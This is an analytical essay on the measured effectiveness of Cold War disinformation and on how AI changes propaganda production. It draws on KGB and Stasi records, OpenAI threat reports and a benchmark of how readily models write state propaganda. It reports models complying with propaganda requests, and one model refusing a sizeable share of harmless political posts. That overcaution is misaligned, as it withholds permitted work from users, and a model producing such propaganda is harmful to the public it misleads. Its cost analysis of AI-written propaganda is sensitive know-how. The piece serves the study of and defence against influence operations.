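# How effective historical disinformation campaigns were, and what that predicts for AI persuasion

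## What active measures were and how success can be judged

The Soviet Union's intelligence services and their Eastern European allies used the term "active measures" for covert work meant to influence events abroad. This work included disinformation (false or misleading material spread deliberately, usually with its source hidden), forged documents, front groups, bribery, and agents of influence (politicians, journalists and others who promoted a position on a foreign service's behalf). It continued throughout the Cold War, and Russia's intelligence services now use many of the same methods online.

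Historians agree that intelligence services put a lot of effort into active measures, but disagree about what they achieved. Some think the campaigns shifted opinion and occasionally a government's decision. Others think they mostly produced press cuttings and reports that pleased headquarters. This dispute now bears on AI persuasion, because AI systems can write propaganda in any language at almost no cost and argue with people one at a time, and the Cold War left a long record of states trying to do something similar by hand. What that record can predict depends on how one defines a campaign's success and on which files survived.

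The term "active measures" came into use in the USSR in the 1950s and covered open methods as well as hidden ones, according to *Soviet Subversion, Disinformation and Propaganda* (Cull, Gatov and colleagues, 2017). *Disinformation*, Rid's (2017) written testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, defines it more narrowly as covert or semi-covert intelligence operations to shape an adversary's political decisions. The narrower sense is better for studying hidden influence because it leaves out open methods such as Radio Moscow, whose funding was no secret. "Influence operation" is the general term, for any country or period, for an organised attempt to shift a target group's opinions or decisions while hiding who is behind it. Black propaganda names a false source, and gray propaganda leaves the source unclear. In a hack-and-leak, an intelligence service steals genuine documents and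 publishes them to do political damage.

Active measures took many forms. Cull and colleagues describe a forged embassy report about American plans to overthrow the government of Ghana, and agents of influence who did not know that a foreign state was helping them. One East German agent, William Borm, sat in the West German parliament and ran a news agency that put out material from East German intelligence. In 1958 the KGB blackmailed a New York law student, Richard Flink, and offered to pay for his campaign for the state assembly, but Flink had told the FBI at the start.

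### Who ran them

The KGB, the Soviet security service, did its foreign work through its First Chief Directorate, where a department called Service A ("A" for active measures) planned the campaigns and made the forgeries. *What's Old Is New Again* (Walton, 2022) puts Service A's headquarters staff at about 50 officers in 1975 and about 80 in 1985. The total number of people involved depends on whom one counts. In the 1980s political intelligence officers abroad had orders to spend about a quarter of their time on active measures, and in April 1982 Yuri Andropov, the KGB's chairman, made taking part a duty for every foreign intelligence officer, some 15,000 people. Walton concludes that the whole directorate was engaged in active measures. But the decree only shows what Andropov wanted, and figures from the one station for which a defector gave a breakdown suggest narrower involvement. Stanislav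 Levchenko, who defected from the Tokyo station in 1979, counted about 50 KGB officers there, five of whom worked full time on active measures with a network of 25 agents.

The usual figure for spending on active measures is $3 billion, an American estimate from 1980 that Walton calls conservative. It is an adversary's guess at the total for active measures of every kind, not Service A's budget.

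East Germany's security ministry, the Stasi, had a foreign intelligence branch called the HVA (Hauptverwaltung A). Its active-measures department, HVA/X, dates from 1966, and the KGB was behind its creation, according to Maddrell's *Cooperation between the HVA and the KGB, 1951-89*. HVA/X and the KGB's Service A followed joint annual plans, and the 1967 plan called for a dozen joint operations. The whole HVA had 4,778 staff in 1989, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records. Comparably firm figures for HVA/X alone, and for the Czechoslovak and Bulgarian units, are hard to find. Maddrell describes the Bulgarian interior ministry as completely subordinate to the KGB. The Czechoslovak service, the StB, ran an energetic department in Prague. Ladislav Bittman, an officer in that department, defected in 1968 and became the West's best-known witness on active measures.

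In his testimony, Rid put the number of Soviet-bloc disinformation operations during the Cold War at more than 10,000. His endnote cites a March 2017 conversation with Bittman and a book Bittman published in 1972. Bittman had left intelligence work in 1968, but Rid dates the peak of activity to the mid-1980s, so the number is an insider's guess about a period he mostly watched from outside. It is also unclear what counts as one operation, which might be a single anonymous letter or a campaign that ran for years.

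### Six links

To change anything, a campaign usually has to get through a series of steps, and it can fail at any of them.

1. Production: someone writes the story, forges the letter or makes the recording.
2. Placement: someone gets the message into a channel that its audience already uses or trusts.
3. Exposure: a member of the audience comes into contact with the message. (The word has a second sense, the uncovering of a campaign, for which "public unmasking" is clearer.)
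4. Belief: that person comes to think something new, or holds an old view more firmly.
5. Decision: somebody votes, resigns, signs or refuses to sign because of it.
6. Reporting back: officers tell headquarters what happened, and headquarters plans the next campaign accordingly.

In an invented example, an intelligence service wants to stop a country from leasing a harbour to a foreign navy. It forges a letter in which the defence minister agrees to store nuclear warheads there. A friendly editor prints the letter in a provincial weekly, and a national daily copies the story. About 100,000 people read it, of whom 60,000 already opposed the lease. The letter persuades 2,000 of the other 40,000. This is a persuasion rate of 5%, meaning the percentage of people persuaded among those a message reached who did not already agree. Parliament then approves the lease by the majority that the party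 whips had predicted a month before. Headquarters still records the operation as a success after the officer in charge sends back eleven press cuttings and a note on the strength of public feeling.

The campaign succeeded at placing its material and exposing people to it, but it changed their beliefs slightly and did not affect any decisions. Everything in the folder is true, but a historian who finds only the folder will have evidence of the placement and exposure and not of the campaign's weak effects.

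Real campaigns did not always go through the links in order. A bribe influences a decision without changing anyone's beliefs. A forgery may be meant for only one reader. A false story can move a minister who doesn't believe it, if she thinks the voters do.

Some real campaigns failed at the same stage as the harbour letter. In early July 1984 the KGB's Washington station posted forged Ku Klux Klan letters to 20 national Olympic committees in Africa and Asia, threatening to lynch or shoot their athletes if they came to the Los Angeles games. According to Walton, no athlete who received the threats withdrew, and in August the US attorney general publicly exposed the letters as Soviet work. This campaign is unusually easy to judge because withdrawals can be counted, while most campaigns had vaguer aims.

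### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says a campaign worked may mean that the story spread, that people believed it, that somebody acted differently, or that the sponsor gained. Each of these needs its own evidence, but writers on the subject often cite evidence that a story spread and conclude from it that the sponsor gained.

Press counts can show how far a story spread. For example, Walton reports that the KGB's rumour about an American military origin for AIDS had reached major media in 80 countries by 1987, but this does not show how many people believed it. Measuring belief requires surveys of both people who encountered the story and people who did not. To show that somebody acted differently, historians need minutes, diaries or testimony from whoever made the decision. The KGB itself used this harder standard in its dictionary, where the 1972 entry described disinformation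 as data that would give the enemy a false picture, on which he "would make decisions beneficial" to the Soviet Union.

The same change in belief can affect one decision and not another. The 2,000 people persuaded in the harbour case made no difference, but they would have settled a referendum decided by 1,500 votes. Robert Gates, then a senior CIA officer, told Congress in 1985 that Soviet active measures were generally an annoyance but could "spell all the difference" in a close election or legislative fight.

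A sponsor can get the decision it wanted and still lose more than it gains. The Olympic letters gave Washington a useful news story about Soviet lying. Maddrell thinks East German psychological warfare raised tensions that endangered East Germany, and the KGB's campaigns contributed to Soviet leaders' delusions about world politics.

### The counterfactual problem

Active measures mostly exploited existing quarrels, and their planners said so. Rolf Wagenbreth, who ran HVA/X for over two decades, told his officers to use even the smallest "cracks" between their enemies. Bittman said he never built a big lie out of nothing, because people were unlikely to believe it. He collected intelligence on a society's divisions, ignored people whose minds were made up, and aimed at what he called the agnostic middle.

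This advice was sensible for an officer, but it makes a campaign's effect very difficult for a historian to measure. Suppose that 30% of a country distrusts its army when a campaign begins and 40% when it ends. The campaign's effect is 40% minus the level distrust would have reached without it, known as the counterfactual, which nobody observes. If distrust was already rising and would have reached 39% anyway, the campaign added one percentage point, and if it would have reached 40%, the campaign added nothing.

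A before-and-after comparison can also hide an effect. If distrust falls from 30% to 28% but would otherwise have fallen to 24%, the campaign added four points even though it looks like a failure. A continuing trend therefore doesn't show whether a campaign worked. But simple before-and-after comparisons tend to overstate effects, because officers looked for subjects on which feeling already ran high. Where that feeling was also rising, the comparison includes a rise that would have happened anyway. Following Wagenbreth's advice closely therefore made an officer's own contribution harder to measure.

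Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official who backed the American effort against Soviet disinformation in the 1980s, noted that Moscow ran active measures alongside its open diplomacy and propaganda, so nobody could run a controlled experiment to separate their effects. He still thought it significant that the Kremlin kept paying for active measures, and Walton thinks the same can be said today. This is weak evidence, because it shows only that the sponsor believed in the campaigns, and a sponsor who judges them by folders of press cuttings may go on believing in them for a long time even if they don't work.

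Opening the archives would not by itself show whether a campaign worked. Before the Italian election of 1948, the CIA secretly funded the Christian Democrats and spread forged documents, while the US government openly linked future aid to a communist defeat. The Christian Democrats won, but the CIA's own historians, who have access to all the records, still disagree about whether the covert campaign made any difference.

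Researchers can separate a campaign's effect from other influences in several ways, though few Cold War campaigns allow them. Sometimes an accident, such as the reach of a radio signal, exposes one town to a campaign but not a similar town, so researchers can compare the two. Sometimes opinion departs sharply from its earlier trend just when the message arrives. Occasionally a decision-maker's papers show that he relied on the forgery. Researchers can also run experiments that randomly assign who sees a message, and most modern evidence on persuasion comes from such experiments.

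### Is success a fact or a reputation?

David Robarge, the CIA's chief historian, describes the conventional test of covert action as whether it accomplished the policy objectives it was meant to help with. This test only works if the objectives are clear enough to check. Under a 1980 presidential finding (the order that authorises an American covert action), the CIA was to resist Cuban-backed subversion in Honduras, but the finding didn't specify how much resistance would be enough. Disinformation tends to have even vaguer goals, such as discrediting a government, with no clear point at which the government counts as discredited.

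One school of intelligence scholars goes further and holds that success is a lasting label influential observers attach to an operation, rather than a property of the operation. These scholars say observers judge separately whether the operation met its aims, whether the service ran it properly (with authorisation, secrecy and no lost agents), and how it affected the sponsor's politics and reputation. Their best example is the coup the CIA sponsored in Guatemala in 1954. The government of Jacobo Árbenz collapsed, and American officials reused the techniques across Latin America. Yet according to the agency's official history, the paramilitary operation seemed beyond saving just before the collapse, and the CIA never found out why the government fell.

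These scholars also notice that sponsor and target often agree a campaign worked. The sponsor looks powerful, and the loser can blame foreign interference, as the Italian left did after its election defeats. So when a KGB veteran and an outraged victim both call a campaign devastating, historians should not treat them as independent witnesses. The same caution applies to statistics such as the much-cited finding that covert regime change works 39% of the time, because someone had to judge whether each case succeeded.

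As a definition of success, though, this is too loose. If a campaign succeeds whenever the right people think it did, then a service that fools its own minister has succeeded, and it no longer matters whether distrust would have reached 39% without the campaign. That question has an answer even when nobody can find it. The scholars fairly reply that any measurement needs someone to choose the aim and the dates, and that the Iranian coup of 1953 looks different when judged in 1954 than after the revolution of 1979. The remedy is to state the aim and the dates, then ask what would have happened over that period without the campaign.

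### What the evidence is worth

Almost all the surviving documents come from the side that ran the campaigns. They describe in detail how material was produced and placed, but contain little about whether people believed it and almost nothing about decisions in the target country. The record also has large gaps. The KGB's foreign intelligence archive is closed, and Russia's six-volume official history of foreign intelligence mentions active measures only briefly and, in Walton's view, misleadingly.

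Most of the HVA's files were shredded. *The "Rosenholz-Archives" Myth and Reality* (2012), a peer-reviewed article on what remains, reports that the shredding began in November 1989, continued into 1990 after protesters had taken over Stasi headquarters, and produced a hundred truckloads of paper. Files survive for about 13,000 of the service's 63,000 operations, generally the least important ones. The "Rosenholz" microfilm, which the CIA obtained and later shared with Germany, is a card index of people and operation numbers. It can help identify an agent but doesn't describe what a campaign did. The article's account of the destruction is more convincing than Maddrell's claim that the West German government let KGB officers destroy most of the archive, because the article relies on paperwork from the dissolution and West Germany had no authority in East Berlin before October 1990.

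The best surviving documents are the copies in Sofia, Prague and Berlin. They exist because the KGB wanted a proposal or a letter for every operation the HVA planned, and wrote to the HVA from Moscow every day. A paper written at the time for colleagues rather than the public, and confirmed by a second archive, is about the best evidence available in this field. But an order doesn't prove that an operation took place. In July 1971 KGB headquarters told its New York station to set off a bomb in a black district of the city and blame the Jewish Defense League. Walton, who describes the order, found no evidence of whether anyone carried it out.

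The notes of Vasili Mitrokhin, an archivist in the KGB's foreign directorate whose material reached the West in 1992, rank below those copies as evidence. They give the widest view from inside Moscow, but they are one man's selection, and nobody outside Russia can check them against the originals. Even a perfect copy of a KGB report reproduces the KGB's opinion of its own work, which could be much too favorable, as Maddrell found with the 1980 campaign against the West German politician Franz Josef Strauß.

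Defectors and retired officers explain methods better than any file does, but they also had books to sell and new hosts to please. Cull and colleagues note that one American foundation that looked after Soviet defectors acted as their literary agent. Each officer also saw little of the service beyond his own work, so even an honest memoir can mistake one desk for the whole. Müller-Enbergs (2021), in *Die HVA und ihre Militärspionage*, describes HVA officers working two to a room without knowing each other's cases, and a chief, Markus Wolf, who relied on digests and did not read the case files. Wagenbreth's remark about cracks, which nearly every account of HVA/X repeats, reached Rid through a 1992 book by two former Stasi officers, Günter Bohnsack and Herbert Brehmer. Müller-Enbergs adds that the HVA's reports had to get past the minister, Erich Mielke, so they reflect what he would accept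 as well as what the service knew.

American government reports from the 1980s undercount Soviet disinformation. Kathleen Bailey, who headed the interagency group that exposed Soviet forgeries, recalled that the group often knew a story came from Moscow but kept quiet because it lacked proof. The cases it did publish are therefore fairly reliable. For current Russian campaigns, the closest substitute for an archive is leaked material, such as the internal papers of the Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor, that journalists obtained in 2024. Contractors write such papers to keep a client paying, so any claims of reach in them may be inflated, and whoever leaks the papers decides what to leave out.

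Gaps in the available records may also skew the history geographically. Rid's 2020 book *Active Measures*, which warns against exaggerating what disinformation achieves, concentrates on the East–West divide, according to a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. The review adds that such histories can only cover places where governments have released the records. Yet Maddrell thinks the KGB did best in the Third World, where newspapers were more credulous and governments less stable, and historians have mostly read files from other countries.

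## Producing propaganda in volume, by hand and with AI

AI changes production more clearly than any other stage of a propaganda campaign, but how much this helps a propagandist depends on whether earlier campaigns ran short of material. The fullest evidence on that comes from the East German army, which ran its own propaganda programme against West Germany, largely separate from the Stasi's.

### Thirty-six million copies

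*Spezialpropaganda* (Cheravitch, 2026) reconstructs this programme from formerly classified army files covering the mid-1950s to 1972. Political officers ran it and called it "special propaganda", a term they took from the Soviet army. They mainly targeted the Bundeswehr, the West German armed forces, and in peacetime they aimed to make West Germany less prepared and less willing to fight. Much of the material was black or gray propaganda, because the officers expected West Germans to dismiss anything that openly came from the East.

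An internal summary put the programme's secret output at 36,643,430 copies. Cheravitch writes that leaflets made up about 40% of this, but the magazines and other serials in the article's own table add up to 36,542,080 copies, which leaves room for only about 100,000 leaflets. East German border troops spread 14,431,000 leaflets between 1963 and 1971, equal to 39% of the stated total. That total may therefore exclude the leaflets, and the real output may have been above 50 million items.

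A small staff wrote all this. The department that edited the magazines from 1967 began with at least 38 officers and civilians, and West German press estimates of the whole staff ranged from 90 to 500. *Contra*, the largest magazine, averaged about 240,000 copies a month for almost eight years. Once the editors had finished an issue, each extra copy cost little to print.

Getting the copies to readers was much harder. In late 1958 the army had 272 agents in West Germany, in 22 groups. In 1959 it recruited another 1,065, but it released 329 of them over security problems and broke off contact with 117 existing agents, and there were 23 arrests and detentions. Its mailing list grew that year from 43,903 addresses to 117,660, of which fewer than 11,000 belonged to Bundeswehr personnel. Couriers left suitcases on cross-border trains, some holding 2,000 fake letters. After the Berlin Wall went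 up in 1961 and traffic across the border nearly stopped, officers put leaflets in waterproof bags and threw them into rivers, or packed them into balls with instructions to cut the ball open.

They also tried sending leaflets by air. Two of their first balloons came down in East Germany, about 155 kilometres from the launch site, and a chemical used in one balloon experiment burned the skin of the people handling it. Rockets worked better, with 24 successful operations by 1961. On 27 September 1963 the army attempted a much larger operation with 60 rockets, 500 leaflet bombs and 500 hand-held launchers at 30 points along the border. East Germany's leader, Walter Ulbricht, was among those who oversaw it. Strong winds kept many of the leaflets from their targets and carried some back into East Germany. In 1969, according to the West German press, border troops drove a truck across the border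 and dumped 50,000 leaflets in one spot.

### What the letters can and cannot show

The officers judged their magazines largely by readers' letters and subscription requests. Cheravitch's figures for each title allow a rough comparison of copies printed with responses received.

| Title | Years | Copies | Letters | Subscriptions | Copies per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rührt Euch* (At Ease) | 1963–72 | 3,429,000 | 5,387 | 4,334 | 350 |
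| *Soldatenfreund* (Soldier's Friend) | 1957–62 | 776,800 | 1,029 | 1,106 | 360 |
| *Wahre Information für die Truppe* (True Information for the Troops) | 1960–72 | 565,180 | 814 | 618 | 390 |
| *Wehrpolitik* (Military Policy) | 1958–69 | 781,300 | 969 | 736 | 460 |
| *Visier* (Visor) | 1966–68 | 120,000 | 135 | 119 | 470 |
| *Kaserne* (Barracks) | 1960–63 | 7,464,300 | 6,498 | 8,621 | 490 |
| *Contra* | 1963–71 | 22,886,000 | 5,586 | 6,429 | 1,900 |
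| *Soldatenbriefe* (Soldiers' Letters) | 1961–67 | 459,500 | 108 | 79 | 2,460 |

*Contra* had almost seven times the print run of *Rührt Euch* but drew only about a quarter more responses. This suggests that printing more brought in few extra readers, but two things complicate the comparison. The officers reported that *Contra* attracted too much attention at West German postal control points, so many copies may never have arrived. If so, the size of the print run was part of the problem, because postal inspectors can easily spot large numbers of identical magazines. *Rührt Euch* also gave readers an extra reason to respond in 1966, when it told them they could write in for photographs of women, and the response doubled by the next issue.

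Letters are a poor measure of belief for other reasons too. The officers received few from Bundeswehr personnel and explained this by the soldiers' need to hide where they served, so the most important audience was the least likely to reply. Readers who were quietly persuaded also had little reason to write. In 1963, leaving aside requests for subscriptions, 9.6% of letters were favourable and 12.5% unfavourable. In 1968 there were 338 favourable responses and 138 unfavourable ones, but 338 is very few for magazines that printed millions of copies.

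The army's radio station, German Soldiers' Radio, drew far more mail. It began broadcasting in October 1960, hid its location and mixed political commentary with western pop music. In 1970 it received 38,858 letters, almost as many as all the letters and subscription requests that the magazines attracted in fifteen years. Only 2,647, about 7%, touched on politics, and 381 concerned the Bundeswehr. A third of the letters came from East Germany, whose citizens were not the target. Listeners wrote to ask for songs and to greet friends. The station's staff acknowledged that the vast majority tuned in for the music, and hoped they would put up with the politics to hear it.

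The officers sometimes admitted failure. From 1956 they forged call-up notices to stir up resentment of conscription. In January 1957 a national Sunday newspaper carried a West German defence ministry warning about them, and in 1960 the officers gave up forgeries because they could see no effect. A false call-up notice is quickly exposed, since the recipient only has to ask the authorities whether it is real. The officers also cancelled leaflet campaigns aimed at the West German navy and airborne troops because the leaflets seemed to achieve nothing.

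Cheravitch concludes that there is little reason to think the programme contributed significantly to public discontent in West Germany or to lasting disorder in the Bundeswehr. West Germans were angry about conscription for their own reasons, and they dealt with the issue through debate, government action and elections. Reminding people that former Nazis held posts in the army and government was one of the more effective themes, but its successes were small and brief. The Berlin Wall and the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia then damaged the message in ways that better writing could not repair.

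This verdict rests on the general course of events, not a measured counterfactual, so it could miss a small effect on some thousands of readers. It is still strong evidence for the narrower claim that the organisation did not need a faster way to write, because it could print tens of millions of copies but was reduced to floating some of them down a river.

### Where writing was the bottleneck

Text that could pass as a local's work was much scarcer than text in general. The East German officers had trouble producing it even though both sides spoke German. A "few small errors in the layout and text" gave away their 1967 imitation of a Bundeswehr magazine, and a West German military magazine had mocked an earlier attempt to fake the defence minister's signature as clumsy. The officers relied heavily on defectors who could talk like soldiers, above all a Bundeswehr major named Bruno Winzer.

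Russia's services had the same trouble online. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inside Syria Media Center, a news site that Russian military intelligence ran with invented journalists. The journalists began to plagiarise each other. An editor who had received one of their articles asked about it, and the odd reply led the editor to investigate. Propagandists linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, the company behind the best-known fake American accounts of 2016, then hired real freelancers who didn't know whom they were working for. Some of the freelancers looked into their employer, which exposed that operation too.

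The agency's staffing gives an idea of how much labor such work took before AI. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025) report in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* that a team of 400 people published almost 1,000 items a week at the peak of the 2016 campaign. That is about two and a half items per person per week, and many were tweets and comments. Even if the count leaves a lot out, writing can't have filled most of the staff's time. They also had to run fake personas across 470 pages, accounts and groups.

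### The 2023 forecast

Goldstein and colleagues, from OpenAI and two university research centres, drew on a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021. They predicted that language models would make large campaigns cheaper and bring in more propagandists, including hired firms. They expected models to write more convincingly for cultures unfamiliar to the operators, and to vary the wording of each post so that platforms could no longer catch networks of fake accounts by looking for identical text. They thought chatbots that argued one-on-one with their targets might follow.

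They supported the point about cost with a simple calculation. Suppose a propagandist pays workers *w* an hour, and a worker can either write *H* posts an hour or review *R* posts drafted by a model. A share *p* of the drafts is good enough to use. Writing *n* posts by hand costs *n* × *w* / *H*. Getting *n* usable posts from the model means reviewing *n* / *p* drafts, which costs *n* × *w* / (*p* × *R*), plus a usually negligible charge for running the model. Ignoring that charge, the model is cheaper whenever *R* / *H* is greater than 1 / *p*.

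For example, a worker who earns $20 an hour and writes 10 posts an hour would need 100 hours to write 1,000 posts, at a cost of $2,000. If the same worker could review 60 model drafts an hour and half were usable, getting 1,000 posts would mean reviewing 2,000 drafts, which would take about 33 hours and cost $667. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) uses a fuller version of this calculation and finds that a model starts to pay for itself when roughly a quarter of its output is usable, and that a highly reliable one could cut the cost of content by up to 70%.

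The saving is limited as long as somebody reads every draft. In the example, even a perfect model leaves 17 hours of reviewing. An operator can also avoid that work by not checking anything, as one Russian-linked site appears to have done.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

DCWeekly.org posed as an American news site, with fictional journalists and a professional template. The Russian operation behind it used it to pass off more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, as ordinary news. Its other articles were meant to make the site look real.

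Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, noticed that the site changed its method on 20 September 2023. Until then, its operators copied articles word for word from partisan outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the outlet's name with their own. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published elsewhere the same day, many by Fox News. Some articles contained leftover notes from the language model. One note credited OpenAI's GPT-3, and others described the slant the operators had asked for. The model also scored incoming stories for importance, probably to help choose which ones to use.

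The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, an average of more than 90 a day. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times that of the busier part of the earlier period. They used the busier part because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, which would have exaggerated the change. They also reported that the site covered a wider range of subjects, based on a measure of topic diversity that rose from 0.29 to 0.45. That measure is an average over individual articles, so strictly it shows that each article mixed more subjects. Guns, crime and international news all became more prominent, and the increases for guns and crime held after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

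To see whether quality had dropped, they showed 880 American adults articles about Ukraine, drawing on ten from before the switch and ten from after it. Readers of either set agreed with the article's main claim substantially more than people who had not read it. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers of both sets found the website equally credible.

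Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the operators may have changed other things at the same time, so AI may not account for the whole increase. The site had employed few writers, if any, and copying and pasting was already almost free. The model widened the supply of usable stories by letting the operators take one from almost anywhere, including Russian-language media and mainstream American outlets, and give it the slant they wanted. Because the site's earlier articles were copied, the survey compared GPT-3, an old model by current standards, with articles that partisan journalists had written for their own readers, and GPT-3 roughly matched them.

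### What operators do with chatbots

Companies that run AI models can see some of this use directly. OpenAI's reports are the most detailed on staffing and describe mixed operations in which people still do much of the work. In May 2024 Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for the company, told Michigan Public (2024) that none of the campaigns OpenAI had disrupted relied on AI content alone.

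Two years later, propaganda operations still used human workforces. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who was polishing status reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents and foreign politicians. The reports referred to hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, more than 100 tactics, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the operation's own computers. ChatGPT refused the user's request to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but a few weeks later the user returned with a report on that campaign's progress. The staff numbers may be inflated because they come from an official's reports to superiors, but OpenAI did find accounts and hashtags online that matched parts of the description.

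The same publication covers Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram. One of its users prompted ChatGPT in Russian and received finished posts in English and Spanish, which supports the forecast about languages. A single prompt produced seven tweets. Six accounts each posted a different one, and these received between 57 and more than 150,000 views. The user also used ChatGPT to work on proposals for election interference in Africa, which included local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

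Operators also use chatbots for office work. The Chinese accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked for code to automate logins on several social media platforms, and used ChatGPT to tidy lists of usernames for spreadsheets and write up their work. Commercial firms have also entered the business. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) traced one Russian campaign to what looked like a marketing company, which was using other firms' AI tools to make videos. An investigator at Alethea, a company that sells disinformation detection, told Axios (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025) that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer such services. Alethea has a commercial interest in saying so, but Goldstein and colleagues had predicted the same thing.

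The forecast was less accurate about hired writers. Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to let propagandists avoid the risk of hiring people who might start asking questions. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) described "Dark Clark", a Russian campaign in Latin America built around a fake research centre. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the centre employed local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and that much of what it published seems to have been their own research. The operators did use ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents. But they mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026),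 a post on a small news blog.

That may reflect the limits of what OpenAI can see as much as what propagandists do. The company can see only how its own models are used, and none of the anti-Takaichi material it found online seemed to come from them. If an operation wrote its posts with a downloaded model and used ChatGPT only for reports, it would look to OpenAI as if it hardly used AI for propaganda.

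### How readily models help

Whether a company's refusals slow anyone down depends on what other available models will do. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested this with real propaganda in *InfoOps Bench*. Their system collects about a million items a week from media outlets and official accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran, and extracts claims that would do harm if many people believed them. The researchers drop any claim that a fact-check rates as true, sample 50 of the rest each week, and ask every model to write social media content promoting each one. They phrase the request in four ways, from a bare instruction to write a post to a scenario where the model plays a news influencer or campaigner. No version mentions disinformation or the claim's source. A separate model classifies each response by whether it repeated the claim at full strength, exaggerated it, softened it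 or left it out. Its verdicts on whether a model had complied matched human ones 92% of the time.

In the July 2026 results for 17 models, the share of responses that repeated or exaggerated the claim ranged from 9% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91% for Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral. Two control tests, one with harmless political facts and one with well-documented criticisms of China, help explain why the models differ.

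| Model | State propaganda claims | Harmless political facts | Facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Haiku's low score comes partly from caution about politics in general, since it also failed to write a straightforward post for 30% of the harmless facts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, looks fairly resistant to propaganda, but it was no more willing to write about facts critical of China. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a post every time and weakened the claim in 35% of cases. The Ministral models exaggerated most of the claims they received, and one of them added deadly pathogens to a story that mentioned none. Newer versions aren't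 always more cautious. Claude Opus 5 complied 13% of the time, compared with about 3% for its predecessor.

These figures measure compliance with requests in English and do not show whether the posts would persuade anyone. Quelle and colleagues expect compliance to be higher in other languages, where safety training tends to be weaker. They didn't test determined attempts to get round a refusal. In Goldstein and colleagues' formula, refusals now matter more than garbled text did in 2023, because they determine what share of requests yields something usable. With the wages and speeds in the earlier example, the model pays for itself once 17% of its output is usable. Claude Haiku is below that threshold and Ministral 14B is far above it.

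Propagandists can choose which model they use, though, so the most compliant model matters more than the average one. Musser found in 2023 that monitoring by AI companies imposes little cost on propagandists who can switch to open-source models. In the Takaichi campaign, ChatGPT's refusal apparently delayed the operators by a few weeks at most.

### Which costs fall

The printing press made identical copies of a text almost free, and AI has done the same for distinct texts. The East German officers had more copies than they could deliver, but they couldn't write 100,000 different letters, each in the reader's own idiom. Such letters are much harder for a postal inspector or a platform to filter out than 100,000 copies of *Contra*. Small firms can now also afford to translate text, slant other people's news and fill a fake site with plausible articles.

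Publishing AI output without a human check saves money but leaves new traces. Researchers could tell from notes that GPT-3 left in DCWeekly's articles which model the operators had used and what they had asked it for. A company can also read any plans or reports that anyone drafts on its servers.

Other costs have fallen much less. An account with 600,000 followers still takes years to build or money to buy, and agents, events and a staffed research centre cost roughly what they did before. The cost of running fake personas day to day has fallen more than these, but less than the cost of writing. This work probably occupied more of the Internet Research Agency's 400 staff than writing did, and the Chinese accounts in June 2026 were asking ChatGPT to automate it.

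## Getting false stories into channels that people trust

The East German army had to find its own readers for the magazines it printed. An intelligence service that got a story into a newspaper could reach the newspaper's existing readers, who assumed that somebody had checked the facts. Journalists were therefore the main targets for planting stories, since persuading one editor could spread a story further than sending many couriers across the border.

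Placement usually took three steps. First, an officer got the story into an outlet that would ask few questions, such as a friendly editor's paper or an obscure weekly abroad. Other outlets then repeated it and cited the first outlet as their source, which hid the intelligence service's role. Finally, the sponsor's own media cited these repetitions as evidence that the story was widespread. A reader who checked would find several reports, all based on the planted one. The KGB's AIDS rumour spread this way from a newspaper in New Delhi.

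*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) traces an example from 2016. By June, fact-checkers had debunked a theory that Google was hiding bad news about Hillary Clinton. On 12 September the Russian state outlet Sputnik ran an article reviving it. The American site Breitbart repeated the story the next day, citing Sputnik, and on 28 September Donald Trump made the same accusation in a campaign speech. Nimmo thinks Trump probably got it from Breitbart. Sputnik hadn't invented the theory and didn't hide its identity, but few people listening to Trump could have known that a Russian outlet had passed it on.

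### The chests in the Black Lake

Operation Neptun, run by the Czechoslovak StB in 1964, shows in unusual detail what it took to make journalists accept a document. Bittman designed it as a test for the StB's new disinformation department. He wanted to stir up feeling against West Germany by recalling Nazi crimes, and to push Bonn into extending the time limit for prosecuting them, which was due to expire in May 1965. He also hoped to hamper West German spying in Czechoslovakia by forging the names of Czechs who had collaborated with the Nazis. Walton's *Cold War Disinformation* reconstructs the operation from about 160 pages of StB files and an interview with Bittman shortly before he died in 2018.

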